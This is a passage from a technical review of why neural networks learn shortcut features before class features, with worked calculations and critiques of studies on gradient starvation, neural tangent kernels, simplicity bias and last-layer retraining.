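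training accuracy = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

Each pattern also has a number gᵢ for how well it generalises. If several patterns fit an example, its expected test accuracy is the average of their gᵢ values. But if the slow pattern is one of them, only its own value counts, because the model assumes that networks use it over the others.

The table applies these rules to invented numbers. The fast and slow patterns generalise perfectly (g = 1), and the medium-speed one does not generalise at all (g = 0) but eventually fits every training example. For double descent, the fast pattern fits 60% of examples and the slow one 90%. For grokking, they fit 2% and 100%.

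| Patterns learned so far | Double descent: training | Double descent: test | Grokking: training | Grokking: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Fast and medium | 100% | 30% | 100% | 1% |
| All three | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

In the double-descent case, test accuracy falls from 60% to 30% because the memorising pattern now shares the examples that the fast pattern fits. It rises again once the slow pattern takes over. In the grokking case, the fast pattern fits so few examples that the first rise and fall are almost invisible.

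Davies and colleagues found a small rise of this kind in a grokking task, division modulo 97. The network quickly learned that zero divided by anything is zero, then did worse than chance on the other problems before it learned the general rule. They also predicted that grokking would appear as networks get larger, as double descent does, and confirmed this with transformers of different sizes.

The main objection is that the model assumes the speeds it needs. Each of the three patterns has four adjustable numbers, and the researchers chose values for all 12 that reproduce the two curves. The equations don't explain why memorisation should be faster than one general pattern and slower than another, or how to work out the speeds from a new dataset. The model shows that three speeds are enough to produce both effects, but not that real networks have three such types of pattern.

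Boncoraglio and Zdeborová derive the order in a simpler case. They study a kernel method, which labels a new input by its similarity to the training examples. For many inputs with many dimensions, the matrix of similarities between training examples behaves like

K ≈ μ₁²C + μ⋆²I.

The matrix C compares different examples, so the first term lets the method learn a rule they share. The matrix I connects each example only to itself, so the second term helps the method fit individual labels. Stopping early improves test accuracy only if the ratio μ₁/μ⋆ is above a critical value, which depends on the fraction of labels that are random.

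The order depends on other quantities too. If the method starts with large random predictions, it can memorise the random labels before it finishes learning the rule. With other settings, it learns the rule well while many random labels are still unfitted. This theory predicts the order from properties of the data and the method, but it covers only a linear rule and a fixed measure of similarity. The researchers do not explain how deep networks, which change their features during training, come to behave similarly.

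### Shortcuts compared with mislabelled images

Shortcuts and wrong labels can both reduce accuracy on new images, but they affect training differently. In Li and colleagues' dataset, about 4,000 training images in each class can carry a patch, and all of them push the weights towards linking that patch with the class. With a wrong label, only the mislabelled image itself pushes the weights towards that label, and similar images with correct labels push the other way. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of the research, likewise attributes the faster learning of shared patterns to more frequent and more consistent updates.

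Shortcuts and class features are both patterns that many images share, so a network can learn a shortcut before the class features and still learn both before it memorises single examples. Evidence from random labels cannot settle whether networks learn shortcuts before class features, because it concerns whether they learn shared patterns before details found in only one image.

Davies and colleagues' three types don't separate shortcuts from class features either, because how well a shortcut generalises depends on the test images. A quickly learned patch would count as a fast pattern that generalises well if the test images have matching patches, and as one that generalises poorly if they don't.

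Methods that use a small loss to identify correct labels can mistake correctly labelled images that contradict a shortcut for mislabelled ones. A network that relies on colour early in training on Colored MNIST has a large loss on the few images with another digit's colour, just as it would if their labels were wrong. Removing images with large losses would then discard the correctly labelled images that show most clearly that colour does not define the digit.

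## Why does gradient descent fit some patterns sooner than others?

A patch and an animal's outline can each appear in thousands of training images, yet a network may fit one long before the other. Much of the difference comes from the size of the updates. A feature with larger numerical values changes the network's score faster, and once the score is high, the updates become too small for the network to learn much else. A classifier with only two weights can show both effects.

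### A calculation with two weights

Logistic regression is a classifier without hidden layers. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and two features, it computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and gives class +1 the probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Let x₁ be a shortcut that equals a in one class and −a in the other. Let x₂ be a class feature that varies from image to image, with a mean of b in one class and −b in the other. Both weights start at zero.

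With the cross-entropy loss, gradient descent changes each weight wⱼ at the rate

average over images of [σ(−ys) · y · xⱼ].

The factor σ(−ys) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong class. At the start it is 1/2 for every image, so the weights grow at rates a/2 and b/2. Each feature contributes its weight times its value to the score, so the contributions grow at rates a²/2 and b²/2. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, these rates are 2 and 0.125, a ratio of 16 to 1.

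The factor σ(−ys) shrinks as the score for the right class rises. At a score of 3 it is 0.047, so the updates to both weights are about a tenth of their starting size. If every image carries the shortcut and we replace the class feature by its mean, the shortcut contributes 2.82 of the 3 points and the class feature 0.18. With time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, the score reaches 3 at time 5.2 and 6 at time 96.

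Now suppose only 80% of the images carry the shortcut, and x₁ is zero in the rest. Write S for the shortcut's contribution to the score and C for the class feature's. The weights grow at these rates:

- shortcut: 0.8 · a · σ(−(S + C))
- class feature: 0.8 · b · σ(−(S + C)) + 0.2 · b · σ(−C)

The last term comes from the images without the shortcut. The classifier's predictions for these images are still uncertain, so they keep contributing to the gradient on the class feature's weight after the other images' contribution has fallen almost to zero. They make up 20% of the images but contribute about 69% of that gradient when S + C reaches 3.

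| | Every image has the shortcut | 80% have it |
|---|---|---|
| When S + C reaches 3 | S = 2.82, C = 0.18 | S = 2.69, C = 0.31 |
| At time 96 | S = 5.65, C = 0.35 | S = 4.72, C = 1.60 |

At time 96, the classifier trained on the mixed images gives the right class a probability of 83% on an image without the shortcut, compared with 59% for the other classifier. It would still fail a conflict test, because the shortcut contributes 4.72 to its score and the class feature contributes only 1.60. The class feature overtakes the shortcut only at about time 8,000, more than a thousand times as long as the score took to reach 3.

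### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this loss of gradient "gradient starvation". They studied how often a feature occurs instead of how large it is. In their model, every image of one class contains a first feature, and a fraction λ of them also contain a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so both are perfectly reliable signs of the first. Training stops when the network gives every image of this class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Its confidence on an input with only the second feature is then at most

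1 / (1 + e^(−λ · log((1 − δ)/δ))).

If the second feature occurs in 10% of the images and δ is 0.0001, the limit is 72%, even though the network gives every training image in the class a 99.99% probability of belonging to it. The proof assumes that images of different classes activate different hidden units from the start, so the classes don't interfere with each other.

To test the idea on photographs, the researchers brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of pet pictures. The network scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. They concluded that brightness had starved all the other features. But unaltered photographs vary in brightness too, so a dark picture of a dog works like a conflict test, and a network that had learned something about dogs could still call it a cat. The result also doesn't show that frequency was the cause, because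 changing the brightness alters every pixel, which makes brightness a large feature as well as a common one.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave a simpler demonstration by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. When they shifted the points slightly so that no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. In the first case, neither longer training nor several common changes to the training method made the network learn the curve.

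They also proved a general result for two features of different strength whose learning is coupled. Let s₁ be the strength of the stronger feature and z₂ the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

so making the strong feature stronger reduces the response to the weak one. The theorem covers two classes and a very wide network whose output is nearly a linear function of its parameters. It describes the end of training, so it supports the claim that one feature suppresses another more directly than any claim about which comes first.

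If high scores cause starvation, keeping scores low should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large parameters with a penalty on the squared score, a method they call spectral decoupling. In the two-weight example with 80% of images carrying the shortcut, the penalised loss is lowest when every image has the same score. Images with the shortcut score S + C and those without it score C, so the shortcut's contribution, S, must be zero. If every image carries the shortcut, the penalty limits the total score but leaves the 16-to-1 split unchanged.

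On a two-class version of Colored MNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. Colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of the test images. When the researchers removed the digits and kept the colours, the network trained with the penalty still used colour to predict the label, as did the one trained without it. But the penalised network was much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour when both were present. On CelebA, with hair colour as the class and gender as the spurious feature, a variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40% to 83%.

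Colored MNIST is an imperfect test of starvation, though. The training labels contain 25% random errors, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, which makes colour more reliable in training as well as easier to learn. A network could prefer colour for its reliability alone. The researchers also tuned both the penalty and the methods they compared it with on the test setting.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

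The calculation has one weight per feature, but a real network has millions of parameters, and each affects many features. The neural tangent kernel is a way to extend the reasoning. For images x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how much each parameter would change the network's output on x. The kernel measures how much a small training step on one image changes the output on another. Two pictures with the same bright patch usually have a large kernel value, because learning from one also changes the answer to the other.

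An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across images that the kernel only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. If the kernel stays fixed and the loss is the squared error, the part of the error that follows this pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. If two patterns have eigenvalues 16 and 1, the error on the first falls by 90% in the time the error on the second falls by 13%.

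Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed which patterns have large eigenvalues in a linear network trained on clustered data, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Suppose cluster k makes up a share πₖ of the data, has its centre at distance mₖ from the origin, and lies at right angles to the other clusters. If V is the average variance within clusters, the eigenvalue for that cluster's direction is V + πₖmₖ². When most waterbirds are on water, that cluster's large share raises its eigenvalue, so the network learns it quickly.

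The direction also counts for more after training. The size of its weight in the finished network is

πₖmₖ / (V + πₖmₖ²).

For two clusters at distance 1 with shares of 45% and 5%, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09 when V is 0.5, and 0.98 and 0.83 when V is 0.01. The common cluster therefore dominates the finished network only if images within a cluster differ enough from one another.

The two-weight example behaves the same way when 80% of the images carry the shortcut and the classifier is trained with squared error to its lowest loss. If the class feature never varies, the classifier ends with S = 0 and C = 1. If the class feature's standard deviation is 0.5, equal to its mean, the classifier ends with S = 0.83 and C = 0.17, however long training continues. A large weight on a noisy feature would multiply the noise, so the loss is lowest when the weight is small.

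Spectral decoupling can leave a network dependent on the shortcut. Lim and colleagues prove that, as its penalty grows, the decision boundary of their linear network approaches the one that squared error gives, and squared error can still favour the shortcut. High scores are therefore not the only reason networks depend on shortcuts.

Their tests on non-linear networks are less conclusive than the proofs. In small convolutional networks, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues depended mostly on the patch in patched MNIST, the background in Waterbirds (a dataset of bird images with land or water backgrounds), and the background or edges of the face in CelebA. In a fully connected network, enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels increased the alignment between the shortcut and the top eigenfunctions. A pretrained ResNet-18 also aligned better with "shortcut labels" than with the true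 ones on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the researchers chose those labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions. A real network's kernel also changes during training, so alignment measured then can be a result of the network's reliance on the shortcut as well as a cause of it.

The eigenvalues can't be used to rank two features that agree on every training image. In Murali and colleagues' stacked pictures, for example, labelling by the upper image gives the same training outputs as labelling by the lower one, so the two features have the same alignment with the kernel. They differ in how much their half of the picture contributes to the kernel.

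### What changes when the kernel can change

A fixed kernel describes very wide networks trained in a particular way. To find out what this leaves out, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, trained the same networks normally and in a nearly linear form. They replaced the network's output f by

f₀ + α(f − f₀),

where f₀ is the output at the start, and divided the learning rate by α². With α = 100, tiny changes in the parameters are enough to fit the data, so the kernel hardly moves. With α = 1, training is normal. Normal training is faster overall, so the researchers compared the two networks when they had reached the same average loss, not after the same number of steps.

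One experiment ranked CIFAR-10 images from easy to hard by how often networks labelled each image correctly when it was left out of their training data. Normal and linearised training both fitted the easy images first, but normal training favoured them more strongly. The result was similar when 15% of the labels were wrong. The normally trained network started to memorise wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images had fallen to 1.25, while the linearised one started at 1.5.

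The same preference made normal training more vulnerable to spurious features at first. Early in training on CelebA and Waterbirds, the linearised network was more accurate than the normally trained one on images that lacked the usual link between the spurious feature and the label. The gap mostly closed later, and normal training ended slightly ahead on Waterbirds.

George and colleagues explain the stronger preference with a model they can solve exactly. Each coefficient θ of a linear classifier is half the square of a trainable weight w. The gradient for w is proportional to w, so a coefficient grows faster as it gets larger. Suppose two coefficients both start at 0.001, and the first feature correlates twice as strongly with the label as the second. When the first coefficient has grown a thousandfold, to 1, the second has grown only about 32-fold, to 0.032, provided both are still far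 from their final values. In the linearised version, the second coefficient would be about half the first early in training.

In the model, how quickly linearised training learns a feature depends on how strongly the feature varies in the images. In normal training, it also depends on how well the feature predicts the label, so the order of learning can reverse. The researchers constructed a dataset whose examples are learned in opposite orders by the two kinds of training. A kernel measured at the start of training can therefore give the wrong order for a real network, although in their experiments on images it gave the right order and underestimated the gap.

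### A proof for the exclusive-or task

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result about learning order without assuming a fixed kernel. The data are strings of d positions, each +1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two positions differ and negative if they match (the exclusive-or rule). The third position agrees with the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the strings and contradicts it in the rest. The other positions are random. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer network on new strings at every step, so the network cannot succeed by memorising them.

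The network finds the third position easily because that position correlates with the label on its own. Neither of the first two positions does. A hidden unit starts to learn their combination only from strings on which the random positions nearly cancel, which leaves the unit close to the point where it switches on. Such strings are a share of order 1/√d. The proof then follows training through these stages:

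1. In a very short first stage, each hidden unit's weight on the third position takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so the two start to reinforce each other.
2. The weight on the third position grows exponentially. The weights for the exclusive-or rule can grow at a similar percentage rate, but they receive a much smaller initial push.
3. The network becomes confident on the strings where the third position agrees with the label. This slows the growth of the third position's weight and almost stops the network from learning the exclusive-or rule.

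The last stage is gradient starvation in a non-linear network. The network trains for about as many steps as it would need to learn the rule if the third position in each string were random. By then, it is almost always right on strings where that position agrees with the label and almost always wrong on the others.

The theorem requires the share of conflicting strings to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as the strings get longer. It also assumes a small learning rate, so it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' theorems, in which a large rate changes the order in which patterns are learned.

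If the share λ is fixed, the spurious weight eventually stops growing. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's approximation, its growth at each step is proportional to

1 − λ − σ(γ),

where γ is the score for the right class on the agreeing strings. This is zero when σ(γ) = 1 − λ. With 10% conflicting strings, growth stops when the network is 90% confident, which matches how often the spurious feature is right. Conflicting strings then push against the spurious feature as hard as the agreeing ones push for it, and both kinds still teach the network the exclusive-or rule.

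For a single idealised hidden unit in this state, the weight for the rule grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ). Starting from 0.001, it takes the following times to overtake the spurious weight:

| Conflicting strings | Growth rate | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 |

Conflicting examples therefore strongly affect how long the shortcut dominates, much as images without the shortcut do in the two-weight calculation. This has not been proved for a whole network. In simulations with strings of 100 positions and enough conflicts, several hidden units learned the rule at around step 500, while others continued to respond to the spurious feature.

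### Averages first, then finer structure

The accounts so far require someone to specify which feature is the shortcut. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) instead ranks all the information in the images by a general measure of complexity, the order of the statistics. First-order statistics are the average values of single pixels, such as the blue at the top of airplane pictures. Second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher orders involve three or more pixels.

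Their theoretical argument expands the average loss around the average image. Each term is a statistic of the images multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to it and divided by a factorial that grows quickly with the order. The low-order terms should therefore matter most at the start of training, provided that the network's sensitivities are not unusually large at higher orders. The researchers present this as motivation rather than proof.

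Two experiments tested this idea on networks trained on ordinary images. In the first, pictures of one class were edited as little as possible so that their averages, or both their averages and pairwise statistics, matched those of another class. An edited bird could still look like a bird to a person but have the pairwise statistics of a truck. If the network labels it "truck", it is following the low-order statistics. The second experiment used generated images that matched a class's low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible.

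On CIFAR-10, a ConvNeXt convolutional network assigned more than 40% of the edited pictures to the new class after 1,024 training steps, compared with 10% for random guessing. By the end of training, at 65,536 steps, the networks often did so less than 10% of the time. Accuracy on the random images also rose and then fell. It peaked earlier and at a lower level for images with only the right averages than for images that also had the right pairwise statistics. The curves were similar for convolutional networks and transformers, and network size made little difference.

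These tests, like a conflict test, show what the network relies on at each point in training. But low-order statistics can include class features as well as spurious ones. On MNIST, images generated to match a class's averages and pairwise statistics are recognisable digits, so these statistics contain much of the class feature. On CIFAR-10, images generated this way look nothing like their classes, and a network that follows these statistics is probably using general colour and layout, which often come from the background.

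Learning simpler statistics first is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that a network can learn a distinctive band of fine detail first. The strength of each frequency in a set of images, high or low, depends only on the averages and pairwise statistics of the pixels, so both the coarse and the fine bands in that experiment were simple by Belrose and colleagues' measure.

Li and colleagues' patch is harder to explain this way. Every class has the same average patch, so a network has to use pairwise statistics to tell the classes apart. The learning order differed between the runs with small and large learning rates, even though these statistics were the same in both.

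### Class-selective neurons and the nearly linear phase

If networks start with simple functions, there should be signs of this in their layers. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for them in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they compared its average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

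selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others).

A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. It then fell over the next three to five epochs in the early and middle layers but remained high in the last group of layers.

During the first few epochs, the early layers were also unusually similar to the last ones, in that both gave similar representations to the same pairs of images. The researchers infer that the network was close to linear at this stage, and speculate that later layers relied on rough class detectors in the earlier ones. The similarity is indirect evidence of linearity, because a ResNet's skip connections can carry early activations forward even if the layers they skip are not linear.

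Switching off the most selective units reduced accuracy by a larger proportion early in training than later, although the effect was weak in one of the three groups of early and middle layers. At every stage, switching off random units reduced accuracy more than switching off the most selective ones. Networks trained from the start with a penalty on selectivity in these layers ended with significantly lower accuracy, while those that received the penalty only from epoch 5 did about as well as networks without it.

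Ranadive and colleagues call the early detectors "shortcut solutions", by which they mean a rough, nearly linear way to reach an answer. They did not test whether these detectors responded to backgrounds or to objects. Their results suggest that a simple early phase can help a network learn, but they don't show that what it learns in that phase is spurious.

### Speed or volume?

All these accounts explain a network's preference by how training proceeds. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) argue instead that the preference depends on how many solutions use each pattern. Many parameter settings fit the training data, and if most of them use colour, training may end at a colour-based solution simply because such solutions are the most common.

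To remove differences in reliability between features, they built their main training set from simple shapes whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. For example, every object in class 1 might be a small white square. They then ran a conflict test with all combinations of these features, such as a small blue triangle.

A fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer all relied on colour far more than on any other feature. The predictions of the fully connected network and the transformer matched colour almost perfectly, so their accuracy on the other features was the 33% expected from guessing. When the researchers excluded colour, the networks relied most on size. On photographs of faces, they relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age, although none of these alone fully explained their predictions. The rankings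 were stable over ten runs with different starting parameters.

To compare volumes, the researchers first trained each ResNet to use one chosen feature, with combinations in which only that feature predicted the label. They then moved the networks' parameters a random distance and retrained the networks on the original data, where every feature predicted the label. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large moves, while those that had used shape, size or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the moves got larger. On a path of low-loss solutions between a colour-based network and an orientation-based one, the networks relied on colour for most of the way.

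Scimeca and colleagues attribute the larger volume to simplicity. Theory suggests that randomly chosen parameters are exponentially less likely to produce functions that take longer to describe. They estimated description length roughly by looking for the smallest ResNet that could learn each feature. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This matches the ResNet's order of preference, though the retraining test put shape ahead of size.

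The retraining test doesn't measure volume alone, because gradient descent determines where each network ends up. If gradient descent learns colour fastest, a network that has lost its orientation-based solution will learn colour next, even if colour-based solutions fill no more of the parameter space than other solutions. Colour also affects every pixel of an object, so the two-weight calculation would predict a preference for colour too.

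One way to separate the explanations is to change how fast the weights learn without changing which solutions fit the data. In the calculation, if the shortcut's weight has a learning rate 16 times smaller than the class feature's, both contributions start to grow at the same rate, but the same pairs of weights still fit the data. In a real network, an experimenter could slow learning in the parameters that respond most to colour. If the network then preferred shape, volume could not be the whole explanation.

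Existing experiments on training settings point in that direction, including the one in which Li and colleagues reversed the learning order by changing only the learning rate. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues report that Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, is less prone to simplicity bias than gradient descent. Changing the optimiser doesn't change how many solutions use each feature. A defender of the volume view could reply that optimisers explore different parts of the parameter space, and that volume might still matter within each part.

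An experiment without gradient descent could test the volume explanation more directly. An experimenter would repeatedly draw random parameters for a small network, keep the draws that fit a small training set, and count how many of them used each feature. If they used colour as often as networks do after ordinary training, volume would be enough to explain the preference. If they used it much less often, the path of training would have to account for the difference.

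Continuing to train long after the network has fitted the data would also help. A network that starts from an orientation-based solution with almost no loss receives almost no gradient, so differences in learning speed are unlikely to make it switch. If random noise in the parameters still made such networks drift towards colour, and seldom made colour-based networks drift away, that would be evidence that colour-based solutions take up more of the parameter space.

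## Does a shortcut learned early keep the class features from being learned?

A shortcut learned early sometimes keeps a network from learning the class feature. In the clearest cases, the shortcut fits all or nearly all of the training labels and is much easier to learn than the class feature. When enough training images contradict the shortcut, or when the two features are about equally hard to learn, networks usually learn both. A network that has learned the class feature may still make little use of it, because its last layer can give the shortcut more weight.

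### When the digit is enough

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten digit on an image of a CIFAR-10 vehicle, much like the paired images of Murali and colleagues. One class had a zero and an automobile, and the other had a one and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

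To find out which half of the picture a network used, the researchers replaced each test picture's digit with one from a randomly chosen picture and left the vehicle alone, then did the reverse. Unlike blanking out a half, this keeps both halves familiar to the network. They measured the AUC, which is how well a network's scores separate the classes, with 0.5 meaning guessing and 1 meaning perfect separation. Across four types of convolutional network and three choices of digits and vehicles, random digits lowered the AUC from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.54, while random vehicles left it at 1.00.

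Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a two-layer network. In their data, one coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. A second coordinate is 0 in one class and randomly +1 or −1 in the other. Both identify the class perfectly, but the second has the same average in both classes, so a linear function cannot use it. After a few large-batch steps, the network makes almost no errors on new examples. By then, its weight on the second coordinate has hardly changed, and its weight on the first is larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

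An easy feature can keep a network from learning harder ones even when it is imperfect. In another artificial dataset, one easy coordinate could predict the label correctly at most 95% of the time. The other 49 coordinates predicted it perfectly, but positive and negative examples alternated along them in seven bands. Networks trained without the easy coordinate learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it reached about 95% on new examples and between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples. Their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the easy coordinate, so they were not using the bands. They had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the easy coordinate could not classify.

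These tests do not show the order of learning, because the researchers tested the networks only after training on the stacked pictures had stopped, when the loss fell below 0.01. The vehicles may have affected the answers briefly at the start of training, or not at all.

### What a few exceptions change

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the stacked-picture experiment with a ResNet-20. The upper half was always a zero or a one. The lower half defined the class and showed a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. To add exceptions, they varied the share of training pictures in which the upper digit matched the label, using 100%, 99% and 95%.

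When the upper digit always matched the lower image's class in training, accuracy was 0% on the combination of upper and lower images where the network did worst, so the network followed the digit even when the lower image contradicted it. When 1% or 5% of the training examples broke this match, the networks learned the lower images well. They did even better when a black rectangle replaced the upper digit, which suggests that the digit still influenced them.

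The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations of the last convolutional layer, using pictures whose halves matched no more often than chance. Even when the network had been trained on pictures whose halves always matched, the probe distinguished sevens from nines and coats from dresses with high accuracy, although the network itself scored 0% on the combination it did worst on. The probe did not distinguish cars from trucks nearly as well after this training, but when 1% or 5% of the network's training pictures had mismatched halves, its accuracy was almost as high as that of a network trained on the vehicles alone.

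A test of the network's answers can make a shortcut seem to exclude the class features more completely than it does. Shah and colleagues' experiment with vehicles combined the two conditions that make exclusion most likely: the shortcut predicted the class perfectly, and it was much easier to learn than the class features.

### Learned but outvoted

Kirichenko and colleagues also used Waterbirds, in which 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the "wrong" background. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on several versions of the dataset. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group of test images, first with natural backgrounds and then with plain grey ones.

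| Training images | Birds on land or water | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on matching backgrounds was just 38.4% accurate on its worst group, but 94% accurate when the backgrounds were removed. It recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained without backgrounds. Its score for a complete picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird and the background shown separately, so a strong score for the background can outweigh a correct one for the bird.

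The network in the last row of the table was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned any link between birds and backgrounds from these images. Yet it scored 75.2% on its worst group, about the same as the network trained with a 95% match. Low accuracy on the worst group can therefore come from difficulty with cluttered pictures as well as from a shortcut.

If a network has learned the class feature but gives it too little weight, retraining the last layer should help. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only that layer, using a small set of images in which the spurious feature did not predict the label. This matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard tests of spurious correlations. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*) found that, after last-layer retraining, features from ordinary training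 were highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist spurious correlations. The type of network and its pretraining strongly affected the quality of the features.

Waterbirds provides limited evidence about learning order because the network was first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so it already had useful bird features before it trained on Waterbirds. The experiment does show that further training with a shortcut need not erase class features. The stacked pictures are better evidence that a network can learn class features while a shortcut is available, because those networks started from random parameters.

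Qiu and colleagues suggest why retraining the last layer works. In their networks, some hidden units responded mainly to the spurious function and others to the function that gives the label. The first group mostly kept responding to the spurious function throughout training, while the second group developed its response gradually. Retraining helped mainly by reducing the last layer's weights on the first group.

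Their experiments also show that a shortcut can delay learning of the function that gives the label without preventing it. With an unlimited supply of new strings, the network took longer to learn this function when the spurious function was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, after which the delay grew sharply. Even when the spurious function agreed with the label in 99% of the strings, the network eventually learned the right function perfectly. With a limited set of strings, final accuracy was lower when the delay was longer. A developer who trains for a fixed number of epochs on a fixed dataset could see the same effect and conclude that the shortcut had permanently blocked the class feature.

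### Two features of similar difficulty

Networks can also learn two features when either one alone predicts the label of every training image. Vaintrob and Panickssery (2023) describe such a case in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*. They made random 6-by-6 grids of black and white squares, gave each grid a random label from 0 to 9, and enlarged the grids to the size of MNIST images. Each training image was the pixel-by-pixel average of a digit and a grid with the same label.

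A convolutional network trained on these pictures reached about 95% accuracy on new mixtures. It also scored over 50% on digits alone and on grids alone, where guessing would give 10%, so it had learned a good deal about both.

Vaintrob and Panickssery explain this with what they call a low-hanging fruit prior. At each point, gradient descent makes whatever change lowers the loss most easily, rather than searching for the simplest complete solution. It may learn a detail of the digits at one step and a detail of the grids at the next. Suppose a useful partial solution requires ten correct yes-or-no settings. Finding two such solutions one after the other by guessing takes at most 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 tries. Finding a single solution with 20 settings, none of which helps until all are right, can take 2²⁰, or about a million. Two rough methods can therefore be easier to find than one elegant method,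 even if they are no simpler in total.

Their second calculation helps explain why the network doesn't stop after learning one feature. If the network can identify the class from the digit in 90% of the pictures and guesses among ten classes on the rest, the average loss is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. If the grid also identifies the class in 90% of the pictures, independently of the digit, the network has to guess on only 1% and the loss falls to 0.023. Learning the second feature still reduces the loss because the first leaves errors. In Shah and colleagues' pictures, by contrast, a network that can tell a zero from a one makes almost no errors.

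The evidence for the broader idea is thin. Vaintrob and Panickssery say that the network learned both tasks at comparable rates, but they chose tasks of roughly equal complexity, so the result does not show what happens when one is much easier. Their later analyses looked for separate digit and grid mechanisms in a modified network, which had been deliberately taught both tasks through extra pretraining on plain digits and plain grids. Based on quick checks, they thought the original network behaved similarly.

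In a network trained on modular addition, some partial solutions appeared one at a time, but pairs and triples often appeared together. If the network had always made only the easiest improvement available, the partial solutions should all have appeared one at a time.

### When the class feature takes over

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network to sort Colored MNIST images into two classes, digits below 5 and digits from 5 upwards. The network learned the shortcut, colour, rapidly at the start of training, and the class feature, the digit, became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the network's reliance on colour, and using smaller batches reduced it.

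The effect of the noise may come from memorisation. Random noise gives every image its own details, which the network can use to fit the images with the "wrong" colour without learning the digit.

To explain the effect of batch size, Li, Gai and Zhang model training as a repeated game in which each image is a player. An image's strategy is the part of the network that its gradient mainly trains, either the class-feature part or the shortcut part. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss after an update. Their formula gives these payoffs for one choice of settings, at a point where the network has learned some of the shortcut and none of the class feature:

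| | Update trains the class-feature part | Update trains the shortcut part |
|---|---|---|
| Image follows the class feature | 1.25 | −0.63 |
| Image follows the shortcut | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If every image follows the class feature, each gains 1.25, compared with 0.50 if every image follows the shortcut. But if an update is equally likely to train either part, an image gains an average of 0.31 by following the class feature and 0.38 by following the shortcut, so the shortcut is the safer strategy. Li, Gai and Zhang prove that in their model full-batch gradient descent favours the shortcut, while the randomness of small batches favours the class feature.

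The model assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features after the early phase of training. It can therefore explain how a network shifts from the shortcut to the class feature, but not how it learns the class feature, and Shah and colleagues' results on vehicles suggest that networks do not always learn it. The shift also depends on other settings, including the learning rate. In Barsbey and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, networks trained with a small learning rate kept relying on colour.

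### Can weight decay predict the switch?

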